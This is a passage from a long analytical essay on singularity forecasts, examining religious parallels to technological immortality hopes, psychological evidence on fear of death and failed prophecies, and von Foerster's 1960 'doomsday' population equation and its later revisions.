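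Geraci thinks the modern hopes result from the ancient ones, but people could have arrived at them independently. Anyone with a failing body who imagines a better one will imagine a body that does not age. Scholars who want to show that one manuscript was copied from another look for shared oddities, such as the same spelling mistake. The closest thing to a shared oddity here is a two-stage ending. In Revelation, Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before God replaces the world, and Moravec expected machines to create a comfortable paradise on earth before uploaded minds left biology behind. Geraci and Robinson see obvious influence. But machines that kept improving might well make people rich first and outgrow them later, so forecasters could have arrived at that order without borrowing it. Kurzweil's own words are better evidence of influence. Geraci points out that Kurzweil described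 his work as a "spiritual quest" and wrote that people need a new religion.

### The contrast with Japan

Geraci had already compared the United States with Japan in *Spiritual robots* (2006). In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, a sacred power called *kami* can be present in rocks, rivers, people and manufactured things. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential to become a buddha. When industrial robots first arrived in Japanese factories, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. In 1928 some people prayed to a golden automaton that Makoto Nishimura had built to celebrate Emperor Hirohito's accession.

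Geraci concludes that religion directly affects how a culture makes and receives technology. His examples show that the apocalyptic story is optional, since the Japanese had similar machines and told a different story about them. They are weaker evidence that religion caused the difference, because the two countries differ in many other ways. MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* suggests that the West's history of industrial-scale slavery also matters. It is also risky to trace modern attitudes back to early Shinto, because historians know very little about it.

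The comparison is also uneven, since it sets Japanese attitudes to factory robots against American predictions about uploading. A fairer test would be to ask engineers with similar training in many countries whether they expect people to upload their minds. Geraci admits that nobody knows how India's religions, for example, might affect robotics there, and he calls for more research.

### Newer scholarship

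Geraci and Robinson's collection grew out of a 2018 conference in Bedford, England, held on land that a religious community had believed to be the original Garden of Eden. One contributor, Beth Singler, argues that anxiety underlies both the hopes and the fears about AI. Another, Syed Mustafa Ali, objects that Geraci's analysis leaves out the history of race and colonialism.

Some recent writers apply the comparison to people who fear AI. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes a standard story in six stages: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot fits AI to all six and casts the researchers who make superintelligence safe as the rescuers. Thelot infers from this resemblance that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

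That doesn't follow, because true warnings fit the story too. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Their account had a harmful present, a prophecy, a danger to life on earth and, eventually, a rescue by international treaty. They were right, and governments would have made a serious mistake by dismissing them for sounding like prophets. Thelot also combines different people's beliefs into one story. Some writers expect either utopia or extinction, depending on how the machines turn out, but many optimists dismiss the danger and many pessimists expect no utopia.

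Scholars can also read religion into language that is barely religious. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) objects that promoters of such AI, which would match people across nearly all intellectual tasks, describe it in "quasi-divine terms". Its example is Kurzweil's billionfold figure for 2045, which is hard to measure but not divine. The investor Ian Hogarth did use the phrase "God-like AI", but he was warning that such AI could make humanity obsolete or destroy it.

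Other research examines how people use AI now. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) studies people who ask chatbots about faith, morality and the meaning of life, and finds that earlier work was largely conceptual or limited to particular systems. Such research may show whether people treat chatbots as spiritual authorities, but it has little bearing on Kurzweil's forecasts, since someone can ask a chatbot to explain a psalm without expecting a singularity.

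### Groups built around the idea

The engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a church of AI called Way of the Future. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) dates the attempt to 2015 and quotes its stated aims, including "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". In *Dürfen Maschinen denken (können)?*, a speech at a German Catholic convention, Wendland (2022) said the founders planned to build their god, worship it, and remind it who had made it, in the hope of favours. Wendland added that the church had closed after five years and donated its remaining money.

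Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies, minds and lifespans. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, Cannon (2011), then president of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, explains that the association is neither a religious organisation nor affiliated with one, but supports its members in their own religious affiliations. Cannon calls himself a transhumanist but not necessarily a believer in the singularity.

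A Facebook group called Singularity 2045 asked its followers to send a message to friends or strangers on the first day of every month, at 20:45 or earlier. One sample message promised a "technological utopia". The group set 2045 as its deadline and held that raising awareness would make the singularity happen sooner.

A few groups have made a religion of AI, or something close to one, but we cannot infer from them what most people who expect a singularity are like. Singularity University, which opened in California with money from Google and several entrepreneurs, used Kurzweil's books as textbooks and received more than 1,200 applications for the 40 places on its first graduate programme. It taught executives how technology might change their industries, so it resembled a business school more than a religious group.

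### Answers to the "rapture of the nerds" charge

Some Protestants believe in the Rapture, an event in which Christ will lift living believers up to heaven. The science-fiction writer Cory Doctorow compared the singularity to it in *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, his interview with Kurzweil. Doctorow could not decide whether the singularity was a technical belief system or a spiritual one. He described it as promising that people who live right will see a moment of Rapture, when their flesh falls away and their minds become immortal. Kurzweil told him that there would be "no single great leap" and that people would merge with their technology in many small steps. His reply addresses whether the change would be sudden, but it leaves open whether people believe in the singularity because they want it to save them.

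The prediction of personal immortality could be true even if it grew out of religious hopes. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to judge a belief by its origin instead of by the evidence for it. The astronomer Johannes Kepler believed the Sun was at the centre of the planetary system partly because he saw it as an image of God the Father, and he was right about its position. A belief's origin can still weaken the case for it. If someone would have expected immortality whatever the evidence, their confidence is not evidence for or against it.

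Defenders also point out that people build computers, whereas God and his angels are supernatural. This makes the forecasts easier to check, because anyone can measure what a computer does. But people can still treat a computer as sacred, as in Levandowski's plan, and the distinction does not satisfy scholars who define religion without reference to the supernatural. Geraci uses the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. That definition covers transhumanism, but it also covers a debate about whether people may eat animals, so calling something a religion in this sense is hardly an accusation.

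Many people who take superintelligence seriously are afraid of it. Geraci considers apocalyptic believers fundamentally optimistic, because they expect a better world after this one, and he says that films which end in destruction are not really apocalyptic. By his definition, the belief that AI will kill everybody lacks two of the four apocalyptic features, the new world and the new body. Religions also contain plenty of fear, but in 2 Baruch the frightened can save themselves by obeying God's law. People who fear extinction by AI want governments and companies to prevent it, and don't think that believing in the danger will protect them.

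Critics can also easily make a secular hope look like a religious one. In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign to eradicate smallpox within ten years. A critic could have described it as a promise of deliverance from an ancient evil by a set date, with missionaries carrying the message to remote villages. The campaign succeeded, and the last natural case of smallpox occurred in October 1977.

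### Believers who welcome the comparison

Some religious transhumanists, including Cannon, see no reason to deny the resemblance. When a magazine writer worried that religious language would make people take the singularity less seriously, Cannon replied that this could happen with people who don't take religion seriously, but that nothing motivates religious people more. He opposes blind faith, and by "faith" he means trust that reflects both how ignorant people are and how far they can shape the future. Unlike the fideism that Bringsjord and colleagues criticised, Cannon's position does not require anyone to believe without adequate evidence.

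The physicist Frank Tipler, who considers himself a Catholic, goes further by identifying the resurrection Jesus promised with a vast computer simulation at the end of time (Paura, 2019, *A Rapture of the Nerds?*). His theory requires the universe to contract eventually, so astronomers can test part of it. In 1998 they found that the universe's expansion is speeding up, which counts against the theory. However, Tipler and the cosmologist John Barrow had already suggested that a future intelligence could change the laws of physics, and that would rescue almost any prediction. Tipler's openly religious claim is more testable than many secular ones, but its defenders can explain away contrary evidence in a similar way.

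Paura concludes that such ideas are incompatible with the Catholic view that God will transform this physical universe into his kingdom. So a believer in the singularity and a Christian theologian can both reject comparisons between the two, for opposite reasons.

### Religion, research programme or political movement

A list of similarities to religion can't show that something is a religion if non-religious things share them. It is more useful to look for features that separate religions from scientific research and from politics. Religions vary too much for any single feature to settle the question, but four are helpful for comparisons with Judaism and Christianity.

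| Feature | Judaism and Christianity | Research programme | Political movement | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What settles disputes | Scripture and tradition | Evidence anyone can check | Votes, bargaining or force | Mostly growth trends anyone can check |
| Who benefits | Often the faithful | Anyone who can use the results | Supporters or the public | People in general, whatever they believe |
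| What members do | Pray, worship and keep rites | Experiment and publish | Campaign and raise money | Build technology and promote it |
| Whether the universe has a purpose | Yes | Does not need one | Does not need one | Yes, to become intelligent |

On the first two features, the books resemble a research programme more than a religion. Kurzweil supports his dates with graphs that critics dispute, and he doesn't restrict the benefits to people who agree with him. Thelot objects that in practice only the rich may be able to afford them. This is a serious political complaint, but being unable to afford a benefit is different from being denied it by divine judgement.

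The books look most religious in the last row, which concerns the cosmic purpose that Bess considered untestable. Moravec and Kurzweil also treat the change as inevitable, which researchers rarely do with their own projects. Belief in inevitability is less distinctively religious, though, since Marxists have also considered revolution inevitable.

Singularity ideas have also served political ends. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and Geraci credits such advocacy with helping to double federal spending on nanotechnology. The monthly messages from Singularity 2045 could be campaigning or preaching. The books are a mixture, and it makes more sense to classify their claims individually than to choose one label for everything.

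### How much a resemblance can prove

Geraci usually leaves aside whether the forecasts are true. In 2010 he wrote that these ideas would affect policy whether or not a singularity ever occurred, and his evidence can support that claim about influence. But in *Engineering Prophecies* he argues that the parallels "call into question the likelihood" of transcendent machines and immortal robot bodies, because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. This argument doesn't commit the genetic fallacy, because it relies on the track record of such visions.

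Its strength depends on how often true forecasts resemble apocalypses. Suppose someone gives a forecast of radical change a 20 per cent chance and then notices the resemblance. Suppose also that 90 per cent of false forecasts of this kind have it, but only 30 per cent of true ones. The chance that the forecast is true falls to

(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.06 ÷ 0.78,

or about 8 per cent. If 80 per cent of true forecasts have the resemblance too, the chance falls only to about 18 per cent. Nobody has measured these rates. The ozone and smallpox cases suggest that the rate among true forecasts is not tiny, but two examples chosen to make a point cannot establish it.

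Thelot mentions a list of more than 200 failed dates for apocalyptic events, most of them connected with Judaism, Christianity or Islam. The list is a poor guide to forecasts about technology, because most of its predictions came from scripture or visions. Geraci concedes that measured technological progress is a more promising basis for a forecast than a dream. The list is also biased, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction that everyone would die. This bias doesn't explain the failure of predictions of paradise, since people would be there to record one that came true.

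Geraci thought in 2018 that Moravec's future looked little closer than it had in the 1980s. Machine intelligence has advanced enormously since 2018, but nobody has uploaded a human mind or brought back the dead. The resemblance to religious expectations is most useful for deciding which promises need separate evidence. 2 Baruch has nothing like Kurzweil's figures for the price of computing, but it does say that the earth will "restore the dead", and cheaper computers are not evidence that anyone can do that.

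## Psychological evidence on fear of death, convenient dates and failed prophecies

Critics often attribute the hope of technological immortality to fear of death. Researchers can test this explanation because it predicts how believers will behave. Forecasters who fear death should favour dates within their expected lifetimes, and reminders of death should make people keener on life extension. Critics also expect believers to become more committed when a forecast date passes and nothing happens.

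### Dates just within a lifetime

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Some of her male colleagues expected to copy their minds into computers. She had listed everyone she could find who had publicly predicted this and compared each predicted date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose account appears in Kevin Kelly's *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), the years matched for everyone on the list. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data.

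Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. He wrote that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person making them. He collected predictions of the singularity and found that about half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming that every forecaster lives to 100. This is weak support for the law, since the other half fell outside even that generous lifespan.

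Maes had noticed, more specifically, that the dates cluster near the end of the forecaster's life. A 30-year-old who expects AI in twenty years satisfies Kelly's law without wishful thinking, because almost any date in the next half-century would. A cluster just before death would be much harder to explain without wishful thinking.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for that cluster in a database of 257 predictions about AI, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from publications going back to 1950. Of these, 95 included a date for the arrival of human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. For 55 predictions, the researchers could also estimate when the forecaster would die, and they calculated the gap between that year and the predicted one. Only 12 of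 the 55, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the expected death in either direction. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the law did not hold in their data.

They did not say how many dates would fall in that range by chance. If the dates were spread evenly over the sixty years centred on each forecaster's death, a ten-year band would include a sixth of them, or about nine. Twelve is close to nine, so any effect must be weak.

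The forecasters' ages provide another test. If everyone expected to die at 80 and predicted that AI would arrive the year they turned 80, a 30-year-old would say it was fifty years away and a 60-year-old would say twenty. Age and predicted waiting time would then have a perfect negative correlation (−1). AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017, practically zero, in an edited version of the same dataset.

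Both tests used predictions of human-level AI, which would not by itself save anyone from dying. AI Impacts points out that the law might still hold for predictions of uploading or the singularity, where the forecaster's own survival is at stake. Maes's list was about uploading, so nobody has refuted her original observation, though confirming it would require her data.

Kurzweil's dates show that the law can be hard to apply to a single person. He was 57 when he published 2045 as the date of the singularity, and an average American man of that age could expect to die in the late 2020s. The date was therefore convenient only because he was already counting on medicine to keep him alive until then. His 2032 date for longevity escape velocity, when he will be 84, fits the law better.

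### A mistake in the spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts predicted no differently from non-experts. AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of 62 expert predictions (34 per cent) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39 per cent). One cynical explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but too distant for a failed prediction to embarrass them during their career.

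Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala's spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. They had apparently identified experts from a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date, where "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. That entry appeared 62 times, the same as the number of supposed experts. An expert who gave an argument or a model could therefore be counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Good, Moravec and Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

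The error undermines the comparison between experts and non-experts, and therefore the claim that expertise makes no difference to these forecasts. It does not affect the test of the Maes–Garreau law, which did not use that column. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' actual fields, with one group for people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI).

| Group | AI 10–25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
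|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All predictions | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a good deal, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away. This may reflect wishful thinking, but people who think AGI is close also have more reason to work on it. AI Impacts suggests a better check for wishful thinking, asking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. If the people who most fear AI gave equally early dates, hope could hardly explain why the dates are early.

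### What reminders of death do

In 1986, social psychologists proposed terror management theory, the idea that people control their fear of death by investing in a culture that gives their lives meaning. If the theory is right, reminding people of death, which researchers call "mortality salience", should make them defend their culture more strongly.

Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, used a typical reminder of death. They asked some participants to describe how the thought of their own death made them feel, and to write what they thought would happen to them as they died. The others answered the same questions about dental pain. In many experiments, people then do something unrelated for a few minutes before the researchers measure an attitude, such as how much more participants like an essay praising their country than one criticising it.

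A few researchers have measured attitudes to life extension instead. Schloendorn (2005), in *Negative Data from the Psychological Frontline*, collected 225 online questionnaires, mostly from psychology students. Some participants first answered questions about death, some answered questions about happier subjects such as their achievements, and some answered no preliminary questions. All of them then imagined being rich and read a letter asking for money to help extend healthy life indefinitely. The questions about death made no significant difference to whether participants agreed with the letter, would support its author or would donate. The most common score was the lowest possible. Schloendorn also tried and failed to reproduce a standard terror management result with the same participants, so the reminder of death may not have worked online.

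Other results fit the theory better. *Mortality salience, religiosity, and indefinite life extension* (Lifshin et al., 2018) reported that belief in an afterlife and support for postponing death influence each other, as one might expect if both relieve the same fear. In an experiment with 360 atheists, some read about an afterlife and others about medicine that could extend life indefinitely. A reminder of death made the first group defend their secular values more strongly but had no such effect on the second. This is the most direct evidence that the prospect of life extension can serve some of the psychological functions of a religion, though it comes from one experiment with about 90 people in each condition.

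Fear of death alone does not explain who supports life extension. Lifshin, Helm and colleagues note in *Women Want the Heavens, Men Want the Earth* that women and more religious people usually view it more negatively. Religious people may feel less need for it because they already expect an afterlife. Schloendorn also found women less supportive than men, even though women have more negative attitudes to death on some measures.

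These experiments recruited students and other volunteers. Even if a writing exercise reliably raised their support for life extension, the result might generalize poorly to transhumanists who have believed in it for thirty years.

### Large replications

The reliability of the basic effect is also doubtful. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues repeated a well-known 1994 experiment on whether thinking about death makes Americans more favourable to an author who praises the United States. They tested more than 2,000 people at 21 laboratories, some of which had help from the original researchers. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17, which is consistent with no effect. Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022) also found no effect in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, having published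 their plan in advance so that they could not adjust it to suit the results.

Rife and colleagues tested an earlier step, whether the writing task makes people think about death. About 3,400 students at 22 laboratories took part. Some of them filled in 25 incomplete words, six of which could be completed as death-related words. For example, "COFF _ _" could become "coffin" or "coffee". Writing about death had a small effect, increasing the number of death-related words by an average of 0.17 per person, or about one extra word for every six people.

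Supporters of the theory often see changes in attitude only after a delay, and explain this by saying that people first suppress thoughts of death, which later rebound. Rife and colleagues instead found fewer death-related words after a delay, which is a problem for the theory. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption*, a commentary on their results, notes that researchers added the suppression explanation post hoc, to account for results they already had.

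Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, reviewed between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis. They concluded that some of the effects are real, but many may be spurious, and most studies were too small. They advise anyone planning a replication to assume a correlation of 0.18 between the reminder of death and the response. Detecting an effect of that size four times out of five takes about 240 people. Rife and colleagues mention an early experiment with 32 people, which would detect it about one time in six. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) is harsher, suggesting that the review may end the theory.

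Terror management experiments give little support to the claim that fear of death produces belief in technological immortality. They do not refute it either, because having people write about death for a few minutes is a poor way to study the effects of fearing it for a lifetime.

### "When Prophecy Fails"

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the usual evidence that believers become more committed after a prophecy fails. It describes the followers of Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and believed that beings from space sent her messages. She predicted that a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe. The psychologists expected committed members who had one another's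 support to keep their faith when the prophecy failed, and to seek converts to reassure themselves.

They reported that this happened. No saucers came, and early on 21 December Martin received a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that the world had been spared. Members who had been turning reporters away now telephoned the newspapers. Festinger used the case in his 1957 book on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done.

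Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared this account with the researchers' notes, using a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers. The argument of *When Prophecy Fails* depends on the group having done little recruiting before the flood date, but the notes describe a good deal of it. Martin said that her job until the cataclysm was to gather followers. Her most active supporter, a doctor named Charles Laughead, announced the prophecy in a letter to more than fifty editors and publishers. According to the book, apparently none of them printed it, but Thomas Kelly found it in a magazine from September 1954.

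The notes also show how much the observers interfered. Members called Riecken "Brother Henry" and believed he had a special spiritual role. On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out, and she fell into despair. When he returned and said his doubts had gone, she brightened and began to write the message about the cancelled flood. Riecken thus helped to rescue the belief, though the researchers had set out to see whether the group would do so itself. Another observer pretended to receive messages from space.

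Afterwards the group broke up. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no sign of recruitment. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Later followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, which contain no defense of the prophecy.

Thomas Kelly concludes that Martin recanted and that belief died. The evidence that she recanted is mixed. She had repeatedly sent her followers into the yard to meet the saucers, so her later statement looks as much like a reinterpretation as a confession of error. Laughead similarly suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Both went on believing in messages from space. Thomas Kelly answers that this general belief doesn't count because *When Prophecy Fails* was about a specific prophecy, and he is right about what the book claimed. But the distinction matters for the singularity,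 because someone could give up on 2045 and still expect machines to save them from death.

Later research on other groups gives the book little support. A Pentecostal group studied in 1962 did not start seeking converts after its predicted apocalypse did not happen, and a failed prediction left a Baha'i group smaller and less enthusiastic. Two studies found that Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less successfully or less actively after failed dates. But the Witnesses survived as an organisation, and the scholar of religion J. Gordon Melton has argued that groups usually survive failed prophecies. In *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, Melton describes these groups' deep conviction that they are in touch with cosmic history, which a missed date may leave intact. Thomas Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find and study than those that disappeared. In an earlier review, he found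 that two of Melton's five examples of survival had broken up immediately.

None of these cases closely resembles singularity forecasts. Everyone in Martin's house knew by morning that there had been no flood, but if medicine fails to reach escape velocity in 2032, people who expected it may disagree for years about whether it has failed. Kurzweil already disputes how critics score his predictions. Researchers who want better evidence could ask believers now what they would accept as a failure and ask the same people again in 2033, but they should not join the movement themselves.

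### The motives of sceptics

Some people who hope to defeat death have used psychology to explain why others don't share that hope. Notes by Cannon (2007), *TransVision Thursday Keynote Ray Kurzweil*, report that Kurzweil suggested at a 2007 conference that people who resist the idea of accelerating change may be protecting their ways of coping with death. *Terror Management* (Freeman, 1996), a message to an online discussion group, had already used terror management theory to explain why so few people want technology to postpone death. Schloendorn developed this explanation into a hypothesis he jokingly called "terror mismanagement". Hearing about immortality might remind people that they are going to die, and they might then defend their culture's usual attitudes by rejecting the new idea.

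This is as plausible as the story about believers and has no better support, since Schloendorn's reminder of death did not reduce support for life extension either. If fear of death can make people either embrace life extension or reject it, then neither response is evidence for the theory unless it predicted beforehand which people would respond which way.

Proving that people have a motive for holding a belief, or that the belief has a religious origin, does not settle whether it is true. The same applies to sceptics' beliefs. Festinger grew up in what he called a thoroughly atheistic home, which may have made it easier for him to think that believers ignore the facts. But the case against his book comes from the researchers' notes, so it does not depend on his upbringing.

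## Growth curves that run to infinity on a given date

Some singularity forecasts come from fitting a formula to past growth and finding the date on which the formula reaches infinity. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday* that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. That date has just passed, and the population was about 8.3 billion.

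The forecast was about people, not machines, but later forecasts about economic output and technology use much the same mathematics. The original forecast is also one of the few whose date has arrived.

### How a population reaches infinity on paper

If each person adds the same number of people per year on average, the population grows exponentially. It doubles at regular intervals and is finite at every date. Most animal populations eventually grow more slowly than this, because crowding brings hunger and competition.

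Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot thought that people might do better. People can communicate and form coalitions against nature, and a larger coalition might be more effective. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, contrasts them with bacteria, which multiply exponentially in a warm dish but cannot think. If more people means better protection from hunger and disease, the growth rate should rise with the population. In the simplest version it is proportional to the population:

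d*N*/d*t* = *N*²/*C*,

where *N* is the number of people, *t* is the year and *C* is a constant. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, shows the consequence by following 1/*N* instead of *N*. Under this equation, 1/*N* falls by 1/*C* every year. Anything that falls by the same amount every year reaches zero on a definite date, and *N* is infinite when 1/*N* is zero. This is hyperbolic growth.

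If *C* is 180 billion and the population starts at 3 billion, the initial growth rate is 3/180, or about 1.7 per cent a year, and the population reaches 6 billion after 30 years. The growth rate has also doubled by then, so the next doubling takes only 15 years. As in Chalmers's speed explosion, the shrinking intervals add up to a finite time, here 60 years. If the growth rate had stayed at 1.7 per cent, the population would have doubled every 42 years and reached about 8.2 billion after 60. That is close to the actual growth between 1960 and 2020, though the match is partly luck, since the real growth rate rose and then fell.

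Von Foerster and colleagues found 24 published estimates of world population, going back to the time of Christ, and looked for the curve that fitted them best. The result was

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99.

The exponent is so close to 1 that the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the population. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent, and the date had a margin of error of five and a half years.

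They added that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But nobody in Charlemagne's time had counted the world's people, and the figures for his time are modern reconstructions, so the shrinking margins don't show twelve centuries of evidence converging on 2026.

### Three good decades

The table compares the formula with recent United Nations estimates.

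| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | −7% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | −6% |
| 2000 | 6.89 | 6.17 | +12% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.89 | +237% |

For thirty years, the world's population was slightly ahead of the formula. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby pointed this out in 1987 in "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*). The formula gives 4.7 billion people for that year, and there were about 5 billion. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the formula did better than most demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and the population began to fall behind it only around 1993. Moffett's *Population Question Revisited* (1994) put the population at about 5.6 billion, and the formula gives 5.64 billion for 1994.

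That near-perfect match is misleading, because the growth rates had diverged long before. The formula requires a growth rate of 0.99/(2026.87 − *t*), which is 1.9 per cent a year in 1975, 2.7 per cent in 1990 and 14 per cent in 2020. The actual rate peaked at just over 2 per cent in the late 1960s and then declined. From about the mid-1970s, the population grew more slowly than the formula required, but it was already above the formula's total and stayed above it for nearly twenty years. The forecast therefore still looked accurate in 1990 to anyone who checked only the totals, although the growth rate could have shown them by 1980 that the mechanism behind it was no longer working.

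### The joke and the warning

The exact day was a joke. Yakovenko notes that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The decimal .87 does fall in the middle of November, but a margin of error of five and a half years is too wide to identify a month, let alone a day. Von Foerster and colleagues also ran their formula backwards for fun and found that the population would have been a single person, "Adam", about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

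Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and he worked on the presentation. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern (2026) found from von Foerster's papers that the authors had originally planned for humanity to "choke" to death. In the published version, our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death".

The paper's argument was serious despite its jokes. Optimists at the time thought technology would feed any number of people, while pessimists expected famine. Von Foerster and colleagues agreed with the optimists about food, since technology had kept up for a hundred generations, but concluded that people would run out of room. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control on births that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. It would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family.

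Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) said that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention. According to *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (Rocha, 2026), he also had a more philosophical purpose. He wanted to show that past data cannot predict a system that adapts, and that people should act before the planet's limits forced change on them. Rocha is recalling a private conversation with von Foerster about the paper, but the paper's call for birth control supports at least the second point.

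It was less clear how the control would work, and MacEachern asks whether the authors meant birth control or coercion. The best evidence he found is von Foerster's reply to a woman in Nova Scotia who had written to him about unwanted pregnancies. Von Foerster agreed with her wholeheartedly and promised to use what influence he had to support women's right to decide.

### Replies to the critics

Mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* to call the paper "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily. The demographer Ansley Coale wrote that most of his colleagues had taken it as a joke and that the theory could not survive scrutiny, according to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*. Von Foerster and his co-authors never admitted to joking and defended both the mathematics and the conclusion. MacEachern found that von Foerster himself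 wrote a withering answer to one letter before learning that its writer had been joking too, and had to revise it in a hurry.

In 1962 they published another reply, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection describes what will follow if a trend continues, while a forecast describes what will happen. Their original subtitle did contain an "if", so they could fairly say that 2026 was a projection. But that makes the missed date much less informative, because a population explosion would confirm the formula, while its absence would only show that the trend had not continued. The original article also contained some real forecasts. They predicted with "considerable confidence" that technology would go on feeding everyone for at least three more generations. That has held up well so far, since the world produces more food per person than it did in 1960.

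Other people repeated the forecast without its condition. SciTechDaily reports that textbooks repeated the equation, usually at face value, and that a chemical industry witness cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 as a reason to use pesticides. The Press' *‘Doomsday’* (1966) gave a finite figure instead of infinity, reporting a scientist's claim that there would be "standing room only" on 13 November 2026, when the population would reach 50 billion.

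The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, so the world has done roughly what "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" recommended that year. A defender could say that the prediction failed because people heeded the warning, but would need evidence that such warnings led people to have fewer children. Couples had many other reasons, including better contraception, longer schooling for girls and fewer deaths in infancy. China and India also used coercion to reduce births, partly because of fears about overpopulation, so warnings of this kind did have some effect, and not always a good one.

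### A peak in place of the infinity

Yakovenko re-examined the curve using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that no single hyperbola fits the whole period. Until about 1700, the population followed a slower curve that would not have reached infinity until 3130. Growth then became about four times as fast, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and the data from 1700 to 2000 fit a curve that reaches infinity in 2030. On these figures, a forecast made in Elizabeth I's time would have missed that date by more than a thousand years, rather than 110.

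After 2000 the population falls below the hyperbola. Yakovenko borrows a method that physicists use to remove infinities and replaces the formula with

*N* = *C*/√((2030 − *t*)² + 32²).

Long before 2030, the 32 makes almost no difference and the curve is still close to a hyperbola. In 2030 the population peaks at *C*/32, which is 8.2 billion because his *C* is 263 billion. He chose 32 to fit the data, but he notes that it makes the shortest possible growth time 64 years, about a human lifetime, and suggests that population growth cannot speed up beyond that.

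The new curve makes predictions that people can check soon. It is symmetrical, so the population must fall as quickly as it rose, to about 7 billion in 2050 and 5.8 billion in 2062. The United Nations' median projection for 2050 is 9.66 billion, with no peak until the 2080s. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) gives the United Nations figure for 2025 as 8.23 billion, which is already exactly Yakovenko's maximum, and the population is still growing by some 70 million a year. He used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower, but they would reach his maximum only a year or so later.

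The predicted fall comes from squaring (2030 − *t*), which treats years before and after the peak alike. No evidence about births or deaths supports that symmetry. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza removed the infinity differently, and his curve levels off. Yakovenko rejects Kapitza's curve because it puts the largest yearly increase in population at the date of the singularity, when the actual increase peaked decades earlier. That is a good reason to prefer another formula, but it does not show that the population will fall by a quarter in thirty years.

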